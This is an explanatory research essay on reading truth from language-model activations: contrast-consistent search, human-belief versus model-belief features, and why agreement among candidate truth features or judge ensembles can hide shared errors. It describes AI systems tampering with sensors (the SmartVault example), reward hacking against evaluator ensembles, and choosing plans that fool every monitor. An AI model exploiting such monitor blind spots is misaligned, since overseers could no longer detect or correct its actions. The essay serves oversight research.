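# Shared blind spots: why agreement among candidate truth features can be falsely reassuring

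## What is a disagreement check, and how can it fail silently?

A disagreement check is a safeguard for people who want to read answers from an AI model's internal state instead of relying on the text it writes. That text can be wrong because developers train language models to imitate human writing and to produce answers that human raters like, and both kinds of training can reward mistakes that people share. The problem gets worse as models take on questions that their overseers cannot check. If a model's internal state contains a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true, overseers could consult that pattern directly.

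A search for a truth feature can turn up several candidates. All of them separate true statements from false ones on questions people can check, so those questions give no reason to trust one candidate over another on the rest. In a disagreement check, people act on an answer when all the candidates agree on it and look into the question themselves when the candidates differ. This helps only if the candidates make different mistakes. If they all track what humans believe, they will agree on any mistake that humans share, and the check will give no warning.

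### Activations, probes and truth features

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the points for texts that share a property, such as a cheerful tone, often lie towards the same side of that space.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and a text scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. To build a probe for tone, a researcher collects reviews that people have labelled positive or negative and adjusts the weights until the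 probe's scores match the labels. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

A candidate truth feature is a direction, or a more complicated function of the activations, that labels statements true or false and might represent truth. But if the false sentences in a dataset all sound odd and the true ones don't, a probe for odd-sounding sentences would label every sentence correctly. Fitting a truth probe in the ordinary way also requires labels from people, so the probe can't be fitted to statements whose truth people don't know.

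### Contrast-consistent search

One way to work around a shortage of labels is to use logic instead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. The researchers wrote each yes/no question twice, once with each answer ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"), then ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations.

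The two texts in such a pair differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. That removes most of what the final word contributes.

A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The method adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

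- consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. It is also zero for a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalises that probe. The total loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 at p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, but only 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0025 at p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.05. To answer a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

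Swapping the two values, so that p⁺ = 0.05 and p⁻ = 0.95, gives the same total. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever assignment of true and false to the groups gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to identify the groups without labels, using conjunctions. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group these conjunctions fall into is the false one.

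The six models tested came from around 2020 and were far weaker than present ones. Over ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with correct labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This suggested that the activations kept information that the output had lost. Burns and colleagues were cautious about that reading because a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so it may simply have handled an unfamiliar kind of prompt badly.

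Later work has made the method look less dependable. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b and got accuracies from nearly 100% down to about chance. On several of the harder datasets, the result depended on the search's random starting weights. They also found that the confidence loss, besides ruling out the useless probe, pulls the search towards directions along which the activations vary most, and so towards whatever is prominent in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, showed that the search can find a prominent feature other than truth. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge the factual correctness of public statements that had both a fact-check verdict and a political label. Nearly every method they tried,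 including contrast-consistent search, produced labels that matched the politics better than the facts.

Another difficulty would remain even with better optimisation. Schouten and Bloem point out that any yes/no property has probabilities that add up to 1, so properties other than truth can pass the consistency test. What people believe roughly passes it too, since someone who accepts that cats are mammals rejects the claim that they are not. Consistency tests can shorten the list of candidates but cannot be expected to leave only one.

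### Burns's plan for the remaining candidates

Collin Burns, lead author on the 2022 work, saw this problem and sketched a larger plan in which contrast-consistent search would only supply the candidates. The plan assumes that a very capable model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It might be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. Burns also assumed that researchers could find all of these features, for example by finding one, then repeatedly searching for another that passes the same tests but is uncorrelated with those already found, until nothing new turns up. The finished list would include the model's own verdict.

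The next step is to pick out that feature, and Burns measured the difficulty of doing so in bits. One bit decides between two candidates, and three bits decide among eight. Burns expected one to three bits to remain at this stage and thought that even ten, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. Further tests that need no human labels would supply these bits. One idea was that a human-belief feature should be unsure where the model's own verdict is confident.

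Surviving candidates are those that consistency tests and any trusted labels have not ruled out. A human-belief feature is a candidate that tracks what people, or some group of people, believe. A model-belief feature is a candidate that tracks what the model represents as true, including things that people do not know. "Belief" is shorthand here and implies nothing about whether a model has a mind.

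Burns did not claim that the 2022 experiments had found a model-belief feature. Burns guessed that models of that time had something close to "what a human would say is true" and nothing beyond it, and that a separate verdict would appear in models that knew more than people. Burns put the chance of this at about 75 to 80 percent, counting cases where researchers would first have to change the prompt or the training a little. That leaves a sizeable chance that the model-belief feature is missing or out of reach. In that case, a search would still return candidates that pass the tests.

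### The human simulator and the direct translator

The worry that a truth-finding method might find human opinion instead of truth is older than contrast-consistent search. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that runs the SmartVault, a security system guarding a diamond. The AI takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, predicts what the camera will show afterwards, and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture stuck over the camera lens. The footage would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

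The developers add a second output, a reporter, which uses the system's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can see what happened. Two different reporters do well in this training. The direct translator converts the system's internal account of the situation into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at each position, for instance, the translator looks for the position that holds the diamond. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone.

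On the easy cases the reporters give the same answers, so training does not favour the translator. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes and the translator does not. The reporters give different answers only when a plan is good enough to fool a person, and by then the developers are relying on the answers.

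Two labels are aliased when they are identical on all the data used for fitting or selection. In the SmartVault example, the aliased labels are "true" and "believed by humans". Christiano and colleagues described a reporter trained on human answers. Contrast-consistent search uses no human answers, but this does not remove the aliasing. If people are right about every question in the dataset, a human-belief feature and a model-belief feature produce the same labels, so any score computed from those labels is equal for both.

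### The disagreement flag

The safeguard accepts that nobody may be able to tell the two features apart, and puts them to work together. Suppose that several candidates have survived, and that each labels a statement true or false. The disagreement flag is this rule:

- if every surviving candidate gives the statement the same label, people accept that label;
- if any two labels differ, people withhold judgement and examine the question themselves.

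In the vault example, suppose there are two candidates, a human-belief feature and a model-belief feature. A robber swaps the diamond for a good fake. The human-belief feature labels "the diamond is on the pedestal" true, the model-belief feature labels it false, and the flag fires. This works even if nobody knows which candidate is which. People may not be able to answer the question from the footage, but they know something is odd and can open the vault and look before acting on the plan. Two different labels on a true/false question cannot both be wrong, so whenever the flag fires, at least one candidate has the right answer.

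If another human-belief feature replaces the model-belief feature, one candidate tracks what a casual viewer would conclude and the other tracks what an experienced guard would conclude. The flag still fires when the guard would notice a flicker in the picture that the viewer would miss. When the fake would fool both, both labels are "true" and the plan goes ahead. This is a silent error, a wrong answer that doesn't trigger the flag because the candidates agree on it. The candidates' shared blind spot is the set of questions on which every surviving candidate gives the same wrong answer.

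The flag therefore depends on at least one candidate being right on each question, which the rest of the argument calls coverage. Other ways of pooling candidates need something similar. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one of the features found without labels would be the right one. The combinations were less affected by some distracting features but did not solve the problem. They also warned that people most want such methods where no correct labels exist, for example to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways that humans would not notice. A method that fails there may give no sign of it until something goes badly wrong.

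### An expert belief under challenge: how fast can anyone multiply?

A recent episode in mathematics illustrates how well-informed candidates could share an error that a disagreement check would miss. Nobody ran probes on any model for it, so the labels below are what such features would presumably have given in September 2026, based on what people believed then.

At school, children multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts that mathematicians long suspected that no method could do better. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov stated this as a conjecture and mentioned it at a seminar in 1960. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in the audience, had refuted it. Karatsuba's method computes 12 × 34 with three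 single-digit multiplications, where the school method needs four. Applying the same trick to the halves of longer numbers, and to the halves of those halves, saves more and more steps as the numbers grow.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster way to multiply large integers and conjectured that the fastest possible method would take about n log n steps for n-digit numbers. For million-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million steps, compared with a trillion for the school method. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021), in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, gave a method that reaches n log n. Most specialists thought that no faster method was possible, but nobody had proved it.

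On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. One is an algorithm that, according to the accompanying paper, multiplies in fewer than n log n steps. The gain is tiny. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives the new figure as n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for it. Harvey, who helped devise the previous record-holder, wrote that mathematicians had expected most of the other results in the release to be true and this one to be false. If the proof is sound, the statement "some method grows more slowly than n log n" is true, and the experts were wrong. After two weeks with the argument, Harvey thought the result plausible but had not checked the proof in detail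 and knew of no computer-checked version. The rest of the example assumes the proof is sound.

Suppose we have three human-belief features. The first tracks the belief of a lay person who knows only the school method, the second tracks the belief found in a textbook that predates the 2021 algorithm, and the third tracks the belief of specialists. Most lay people have never thought about the question, but a probe has to output something, and it would most likely base its output on the school method.

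| Statement | Lay belief | Textbook belief | Expert belief | Correct label | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some method takes fewer than about n² steps | false | true | true | true | fires |
| Mathematicians have found a method that takes about n log n steps | false | false | true | true | fires |
| Some method grows more slowly than n log n | false | false | false | true, if the new proof is sound | silent |

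In the upper two rows, the flag catches the layman's mistake and the outdated textbook's. A team that tested it on questions with known answers would see this and might reasonably conclude that the set of candidates was diverse enough. In the bottom row, all the candidates fail together. They differ in how much of human knowledge they include, but that knowledge did not contain the answer to the last question.

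Whether a better set of candidates would have helped depends on the model. After OpenAI's internal model worked out the algorithm, its activations may well have contained a model-belief feature that labelled the last statement true. Including that feature in the set would have triggered the flag. A model that had only read the mathematical literature would probably have represented n log n as the limit, as its sources did, in which case no reading of its activations could have given the right answer.

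Other results in the same release show how little agreement reveals about whether the candidates are right. One is a proof that computers with very little memory gain nothing from making random choices. According to Aaronson, nobody had seriously doubted this, so features tracking lay, textbook and expert opinion, if they gave an answer at all, would probably have agreed and, by this proof, been right. Another is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Experts had been divided on this one, as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture but many of her colleagues had. Candidates that followed the two camps would have disagreed, and the check would have flagged the question for people to examine. It would have flagged neither the memory question nor the multiplication question. Agreement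 can be counted as a silent error only on a verified question, meaning one whose answer rests on proof, measurement or outcome and not on opinion. The multiplication question will be verified only once specialists or a proof-checking program have confirmed the new proof.

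## What does agreement prove, and what diversity does it require?

On the multiplication question, the features for lay, textbook and expert belief all gave the same label, and if the new proof is sound, all three were wrong. How often a disagreement check fails like this depends on how much the candidates' mistakes overlap. Adding candidates or making them more accurate reduces these failures only if it shrinks that overlap.

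### Error sets and coverage

A candidate's error set is the set of questions that it labels wrongly. Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the error sets of the surviving candidates. A true/false question has only one wrong label, so any two candidates that get it wrong give it the same label, and any two that get it right also agree. When all the candidates agree, then, either every one of them is right or every one of them is wrong. The silent errors are the questions that lie in all the error sets at once:

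silent errors = E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₘ

Here ∩ means the overlap of two sets and m is the number of candidates. The flag fires on every question in at least one error set but not in all of them.

When a question has more than two possible answers, candidates can all be wrong and still disagree, which can expose the error. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) studies panels of language models that each solve a problem separately. In its formula, the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer is the chance that all of them are wrong multiplied by sᴹ, where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, picks the most common wrong answer. With several wrong answers available, s is below 1 and sᴹ shrinks as the panel grows. A true/false question has only one wrong answer, so s equals 1 and every error shared by all the candidates is silent.

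The flag misses no errors exactly when coverage holds, meaning that at least one candidate is right on each question. If coverage holds and all the candidates agree on a question, one of them is right and the others gave the same label, so that label is right. If coverage fails, there is a question on which every candidate is wrong. They all give it the same label, so the flag is not raised.

A single candidate that is always right would provide coverage however poor the others were, because its error set is empty and so the overlap of all the error sets is empty too. More generally, the overlap is contained in every error set, so the silent-error rate can never exceed the error rate of the most accurate candidate. This is why it matters so much whether the surviving candidates include a model-belief feature. Such a feature would still be wrong wherever the model is wrong, but it would limit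 the silent-error rate to its own error rate. Coverage can also come from candidates that all make mistakes, for example if one errs only on chemistry and another only on law.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a program that translates questions such as "area of Ohio" into the symbols of a formal query. The program answers a new question only if every mapping from words to symbols that reproduces its training examples gives the same output. Otherwise it returns "don't know". Every answer it gives is correct, provided that the family of mappings it uses includes the true one and the training examples contain no errors. The proof uses the coverage argument again. The true mapping reproduces the training examples, so it is among the mappings compared, and any unanimous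 output must be its output. On a standard set of geography questions, the program made no mistakes and recovered 70% of the symbols, even though the data did not fully meet the assumptions.

A search for truth features falls short of these conditions in two ways. Khani and colleagues consulted all the consistent mappings, whereas a probe search returns only a few. They also showed that two mappings are enough if the program computes the first and draws the second at random from a region around it that extends in every direction in which the consistent mappings vary. Two mappings chosen this way will almost surely disagree on any input where the consistent mappings disagree. Contrast-consistent search offers no such guarantee. Schouten and Bloem found that its confidence loss pulls it towards whatever is prominent in the data. Several runs could therefore all agree on an input where other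 consistent probes would disagree.

Errors in the training labels cause the other difficulty. If people have mislabelled one question, the true mapping contradicts that label and drops out of the consistent set. A model-belief feature would drop out in the same way, just as mistaken training answers favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Khani and colleagues dealt with this by keeping every mapping that contradicts no more than a fixed number of labels. This keeps the true mapping in the set, but the mappings in the larger set agree less often, so the program returns "don't know" more often.

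### A worked example

Suppose that three candidates each err on 6% of questions. On 5% of questions, the shared blind spot, all three are wrong. On the other 95%, each errs independently of the others, just often enough to bring its total to 6%. That chance is 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1.05%. The three possible outcomes are then:

- all right: 0.95 × (1 − 0.0105)³ ≈ 92.0% of questions
- all wrong: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0105³ ≈ 5.0%
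- split, so that the flag fires: the remaining 3.0%

The flag catches almost every mistake outside the blind spot but none inside it. People accept the answers to the 97% of questions that aren't flagged, and 5.0 / 97.0, or 5.15%, of those answers are wrong, compared with 6% if they had used one candidate alone.

If the three candidates had the same 6% error rate but erred independently on all questions, all three would be wrong on only 0.06³ of them, about 1 in 4,600. The flag would fire on 17% of questions, and about 0.03% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, which is roughly 200 times better even though the candidates are no more accurate. A team that somehow knew each candidate's error rate could therefore take a low flag rate as a warning, because candidates that err 6% of the time should disagree more than 3% of the time unless they err together.

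In Liu's panels, unanimous answers were much more reliable on some question sets than on others. When four language models from different developers agreed on an answer in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a unanimous panel was right only 76.9% of the time.

Adding more candidates of the same kind does not overcome the blind spot. With ten candidates instead of three, all ten are right on 85.5% of questions and all ten are wrong on 5.0%. The flag fires on the other 9.5%, and the share of wrong answers among the unflagged ones rises to about 5.5%. This happens because the seven extra candidates repeat every shared mistake, but each has a small chance of missing a question that the others got right. Almost all the extra flags therefore remove right answers from the unflagged group. With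 a hundred candidates, the flag would fire on 62% of questions, and 13% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in laboratory tests and police line-ups. In one example, a laboratory tests a Roman pot dug up in Britain for a trace element found in British clay. The test gives the wrong result 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and on those pots the test is positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. The first five positive results in a row raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. After that, each positive lowers it, because a long unbroken run is more typical of a doctored pot. By their formula, the probability is about 62% after twenty positives in a row.

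In their line-up example, a 1% chance that the police biased the line-up toward the suspect makes 95% certainty of guilt impossible, however many witnesses agree. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him. Confidence falls more slowly in the truth-feature example because the candidates are much more accurate than the clay test, so unanimity on an ordinary question is less surprising.

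### What one more candidate is worth

Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every present candidate is wrong. A further candidate leaves one of these errors silent only if it is wrong there too. So:

new all-wrong rate = β × (chance that the new candidate is wrong when all the others are wrong)

Adding a candidate reduces silent errors by β times the chance that the new candidate is right when all the others are wrong. Its accuracy on other questions doesn't affect the reduction. A fourth candidate that is 94% accurate but has the same blind spot barely reduces silent errors.

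Suppose we add a fourth candidate that is only 70% accurate overall but is right on half the blind spot. It must then be right on 67.5 of the other 95 points, or about 71% of them. If its mistakes there are independent of the others', all four candidates are right on 0.920 × 0.711, or 65.4% of questions, and all four are wrong on 2.5%. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong falls from 5.15% to about 3.7%. But about 32% of questions are now flagged instead of 3%, and only about one in twelve of the new flags catches a silent error.

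Halving the silent errors is not in itself an achievement, because a coin would do it. If a fourth "candidate" labelled statements at random, it would contradict half of the shared mistakes, but it would also contradict half of the unanimous right answers. Of the answers that remained unflagged, 5.15% would be wrong, as before. A fairer measure compares how readily the new candidate joins in with the others when they are wrong and when they are right:

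new odds of error = old odds × (chance of joining a unanimous wrong answer) / (chance of joining a unanimous right answer)

The odds here are the odds that the answer to an unflagged question is wrong. For the coin, the fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the odds don't change. For the 70%-accurate candidate, it is 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.7. For a fourth candidate with the same blind spot as the first three, it is 1 / 0.99, slightly above 1, which is why ten candidates did worse than three.

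In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman questioned whether a novice choosing between two experts should trust the one with more supporters. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from several people who all accepted it uncritically. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Features for textbook belief and expert belief partly share this problem, because textbooks take their content from specialists.

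The table lists these results and two more cases. In one, the new candidate is right on half the blind spot and as accurate overall as the original three, so it takes much less effort to use than the 70%-accurate one. In the other, the new candidate is always right.

| Candidates | Flag fires on | All candidates wrong | Wrong among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 94% accurate | never | 6% | 6% |
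| Three, 94% accurate, independent errors | 16.9% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Three, 94% accurate, 5-point shared blind spot | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.15% |
| Ten of the same kind | 9.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| The three plus a coin | 51.5% | 2.5% | 5.15% |
| The three plus a 70%-accurate candidate, right on half the blind spot | 32.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| The three plus a 94%-accurate candidate, right on half the blind spot | 8.9% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
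| The three plus a candidate that is always right | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |

### Why comparing candidates in pairs is not enough

One way to check candidates for diversity is to measure how often each pair errs together on a set of verified questions. Researchers who use language models to judge other models' output do something similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, made from five models with two prompt styles each, choose the better of two responses, and compared the choices with trusted labels. On average, the errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculated the effective number of judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

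That figure shows how much ten votes overstate the evidence, but it doesn't give the silent-error rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with three or more models, knowing each model's error rate and every pair's joint error rate isn't enough to determine how often all the models are wrong together. The proof is an example, adapted here so that it involves a fifth of the questions. In the patterns, 1 means a candidate is wrong and 0 means it is right, so 011 means candidate 1 is right and candidates 2 and 3 are wrong.

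| Share of questions | Errors in case A | Errors in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 011 | 100 |
| 5% | 101 | 010 |
| 5% | 110 | 001 |
| 5% | 000 | 111 |
| 80% | 000 | 000 |

In both cases, each candidate is wrong on 10% of questions (for candidate 1, these are patterns 101 and 110 in case A, and 100 and 111 in case B), and any two candidates are both wrong on 5%. The correlation between any two candidates' errors is therefore 0.44 in both cases, and the effective number of candidates is about 1.6. The flag also fires on 15% of questions in both. But in case A the three candidates are never all wrong on the same question, so the flag misses nothing. In case B they are all wrong on 5% of questions, which the flag misses, and 5.9% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

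The difference is that when the candidates split, the odd one out is always right in case A and always wrong in case B. A team that recorded which candidates were wrong on each verified question would see this, but the pairwise figures alone wouldn't show it. Hossain and colleagues ran into a related problem with their judges. When errors were concentrated in a smaller group, the average correlation could go down while majority decisions became less reliable.

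Pairwise figures become more misleading as the number of candidates grows. In the worked example with the 5% blind spot, as in a model that Chen analysed, all candidates fail on some of the same questions and make independent errors on the rest. Chen compared this blind-spot model with a standard statistical model in which difficulty varies smoothly across questions, and candidates err together because some questions are harder than others. If both models have the same individual and pairwise error rates, they give the same all-wrong rate for two candidates. As more candidates join, the standard model's rate falls towards zero, while the true rate under the blind-spot model levels off at the size of the blind spot. Chen also found higher all-wrong rates among real language models than the standard model predicts.

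Liu's formula, which takes the average accuracy and the average pairwise correlation as inputs, has the same limitation. Across seven sets of test problems, it predicted how often a panel agreed on a wrong answer to within about one percentage point on average. In the worked example, where the accuracy is 94% and the correlation is 0.82, it gives an all-wrong rate of 4.6% for three candidates, close to the true 5.0%. For ten candidates it gives 3.5%, but the true rate is still 5.0%. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that each candidate has some chance of being right on every question, even those in a shared blind spot.

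Chen points out that the all-wrong rate β also limits majority voting and any other rule that picks one candidate's answer for each question. Such a rule can be right on at most a fraction 1 − β of questions, because every candidate is wrong on the rest. Replacing the flag with a vote would therefore not correct the errors that the flag misses.

### What disagreement measures

Cases A and B are harder to tell apart than the pairwise figures suggest, because the candidates' outputs cannot distinguish them without the correct answers. Every row of the table except the last has opposite patterns in the two cases. Suppose the candidates' labels are those from case A, but people were wrong about the correct answer to every question in the first four rows. On those questions, every candidate that was right is now wrong and vice versa, so 011 becomes 100 and 000 becomes 111. The result is case B,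 with the candidates' labels unchanged.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026), Afrin and Shihab proved a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. Developers use such judges to train other language models, and the trained model can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. To defend against it, developers often average the scores of several judges, and they often treat disagreement among the judges as a sign that a score is doubtful.

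In the simplest version of their analysis, each judge's score for a response has three parts:

score from judge j = true quality + c + uⱼ

The error c is common to all the judges and uⱼ is judge j's own. The average score contains the true quality, the whole of c, and the average of the uⱼ. To measure disagreement, subtract this average from each judge's score, then square the differences and average them. The true quality and c appear in every score and also in the average, so the subtraction removes both. With J judges whose own errors are independent and have the same variance (a measure of the typical size of an error, squared), the result is:

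- variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Averaging judges' scores does not reduce the error they all share, and their disagreement does not reflect it. Suppose four judges have a common error c with variance 1 and individual errors u with variance 0.04. Their disagreement averages 0.03, but the error in their average score has a variance of 1.01. Four other judges with no common error and Var(u) = 1 have an average disagreement of 0.75, which is 25 times as large, but the error variance of their average score is only 0.25, about a quarter of the first panel's.

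The proof that scores cannot reveal the common error uses the same reversal as cases A and B. Suppose every judge gives response X a score of 8 and response Y a score of 4. Those may be their true qualities, or X may deserve 4 and Y 8, with every judge overrating X by 4 and underrating Y by 4. The scores, and any statistic computed from them, are the same in both situations. In general, adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying a common error requires either an external anchor (an outside measure of quality) or further assumptions about how the errors behave.

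For truth features, the outside anchor would be a set of verified questions. Afrin and Shihab showed that if the anchor's errors are random and unrelated to the judges', they look exactly like an error that all the judges share, so the measured common error comes out too large. Using two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other solves this, because those errors cancel out when the two sets of measurements are multiplied and averaged. If an anchor contains the same mistake as the judges, the common error disappears from the measurement. Labels based on human opinion would hide the common error of candidates that track human belief in this way.

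The alternative is to assume something about the errors, and independence is the usual choice. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) gives a method for working out the error rates of three classifiers with independent errors from how often they agree, without any correct labels. A simple version assumes also that each candidate errs equally often on true and false statements. Let p₁ be the accuracy of candidate 1 and A₁₂ the share of questions on which candidates 1 and 2 agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and rearranging gives:

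2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three candidates provide three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Combining them gives:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

In the example with the 5% blind spot, each pair of candidates agrees on 98.02% of questions. The right-hand side is then 0.960, its square root is 0.980, and p₁ comes out at 99.0%. The true accuracy is 94%. The estimate is five percentage points too high because it includes only the one point of error that the candidates do not share and leaves out the blind spot.

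*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* points out that such a calculation can give an impossible answer, which shows that its assumption is false. On a finite test, for instance, every accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational square root shows that the errors were not exactly independent. But chance alone would produce an irrational root in most samples, so this check can't single out a blind spot, and most people would take an estimate of 99.0% as good news.

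A blind spot also does more damage when a system searches for answers that the candidates approve. Afrin and Shihab analysed a model that writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from a set of judges. Under their assumptions, the average score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most an amount that grows with √(log K). The error the judges share contributes to that bound however many judges there are.

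In the SmartVault, suppose 1 in 200 possible plans ends with a fake diamond that fools every candidate, and these plans produce better-looking footage than honest ones. If the system considers one plan, the chance of a silent error is 0.5%. If it considers ten and picks the best-looking plan that all the candidates approve, the chance of picking a fake is about 5%. With a hundred plans it is 39%, and with a thousand it is over 99%. A silent-error rate measured on randomly chosen plans would be 0.5% however many plans the system considers.

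## Why might every surviving candidate follow human belief?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Representing what a writer believes helps a model predict how their pamphlet, forum post or exam answer continues. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes the view that this training biases models towards adopting the persona of whoever wrote the text.

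Burns expected a model to have a few belief features. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, expected many, because a model that predicts text from the Internet would benefit from features for the beliefs of different political groups, superstitions, cultures and famous people. The number matters for the disagreement check. If a model had 100 belief features, including one for its own beliefs, and a search were equally likely to return any of them, a list of five candidates would include the model-belief feature 5% of the time.

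Models learn to track what others believe. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested this with stories in which a character sees only one of two painters at work, so the model must infer the character's belief from what the character could see. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. The tested models are small or old by current standards, so current ones very probably have the ability too.

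A truth judgment that no human shares is much less useful for this kind of training, because hardly any sentence in the training text depends on it. Until October 2026, a feature that labelled "some multiplication method grows more slowly than n log n" true would have made a model slightly worse at predicting what mathematicians wrote about multiplication.

### What a consistency test lets through

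Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the contrast-consistent loss does not pick out truth at all. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

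- consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0
- confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0
- the probe's answer = (h + (1 − (1 − h))) / 2 = h

The probe reaches the lowest possible loss and answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

Their other theorem shows that a fitted probe keeps the same total loss if you replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value on any set of questions, provided the confidence loss treats high and low probabilities alike. (The original confidence loss slightly favours low ones, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected this.) For example, if p⁺ was 0.9 and p⁻ was 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so it misses 1 by the same amount, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Reversing a perfect truth probe on exactly the questions that people get wrong would therefore turn it into a human-belief probe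 with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that a search would find them. The search result depends on how the model represents the property and on the details of the fitting, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that use no labels then did no better than chance on the reviews, but many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

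In another experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review, either positive or negative. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the probes may not represent her opinion as such, because a probe that only detected whether two words in the prompt matched would give the same results.

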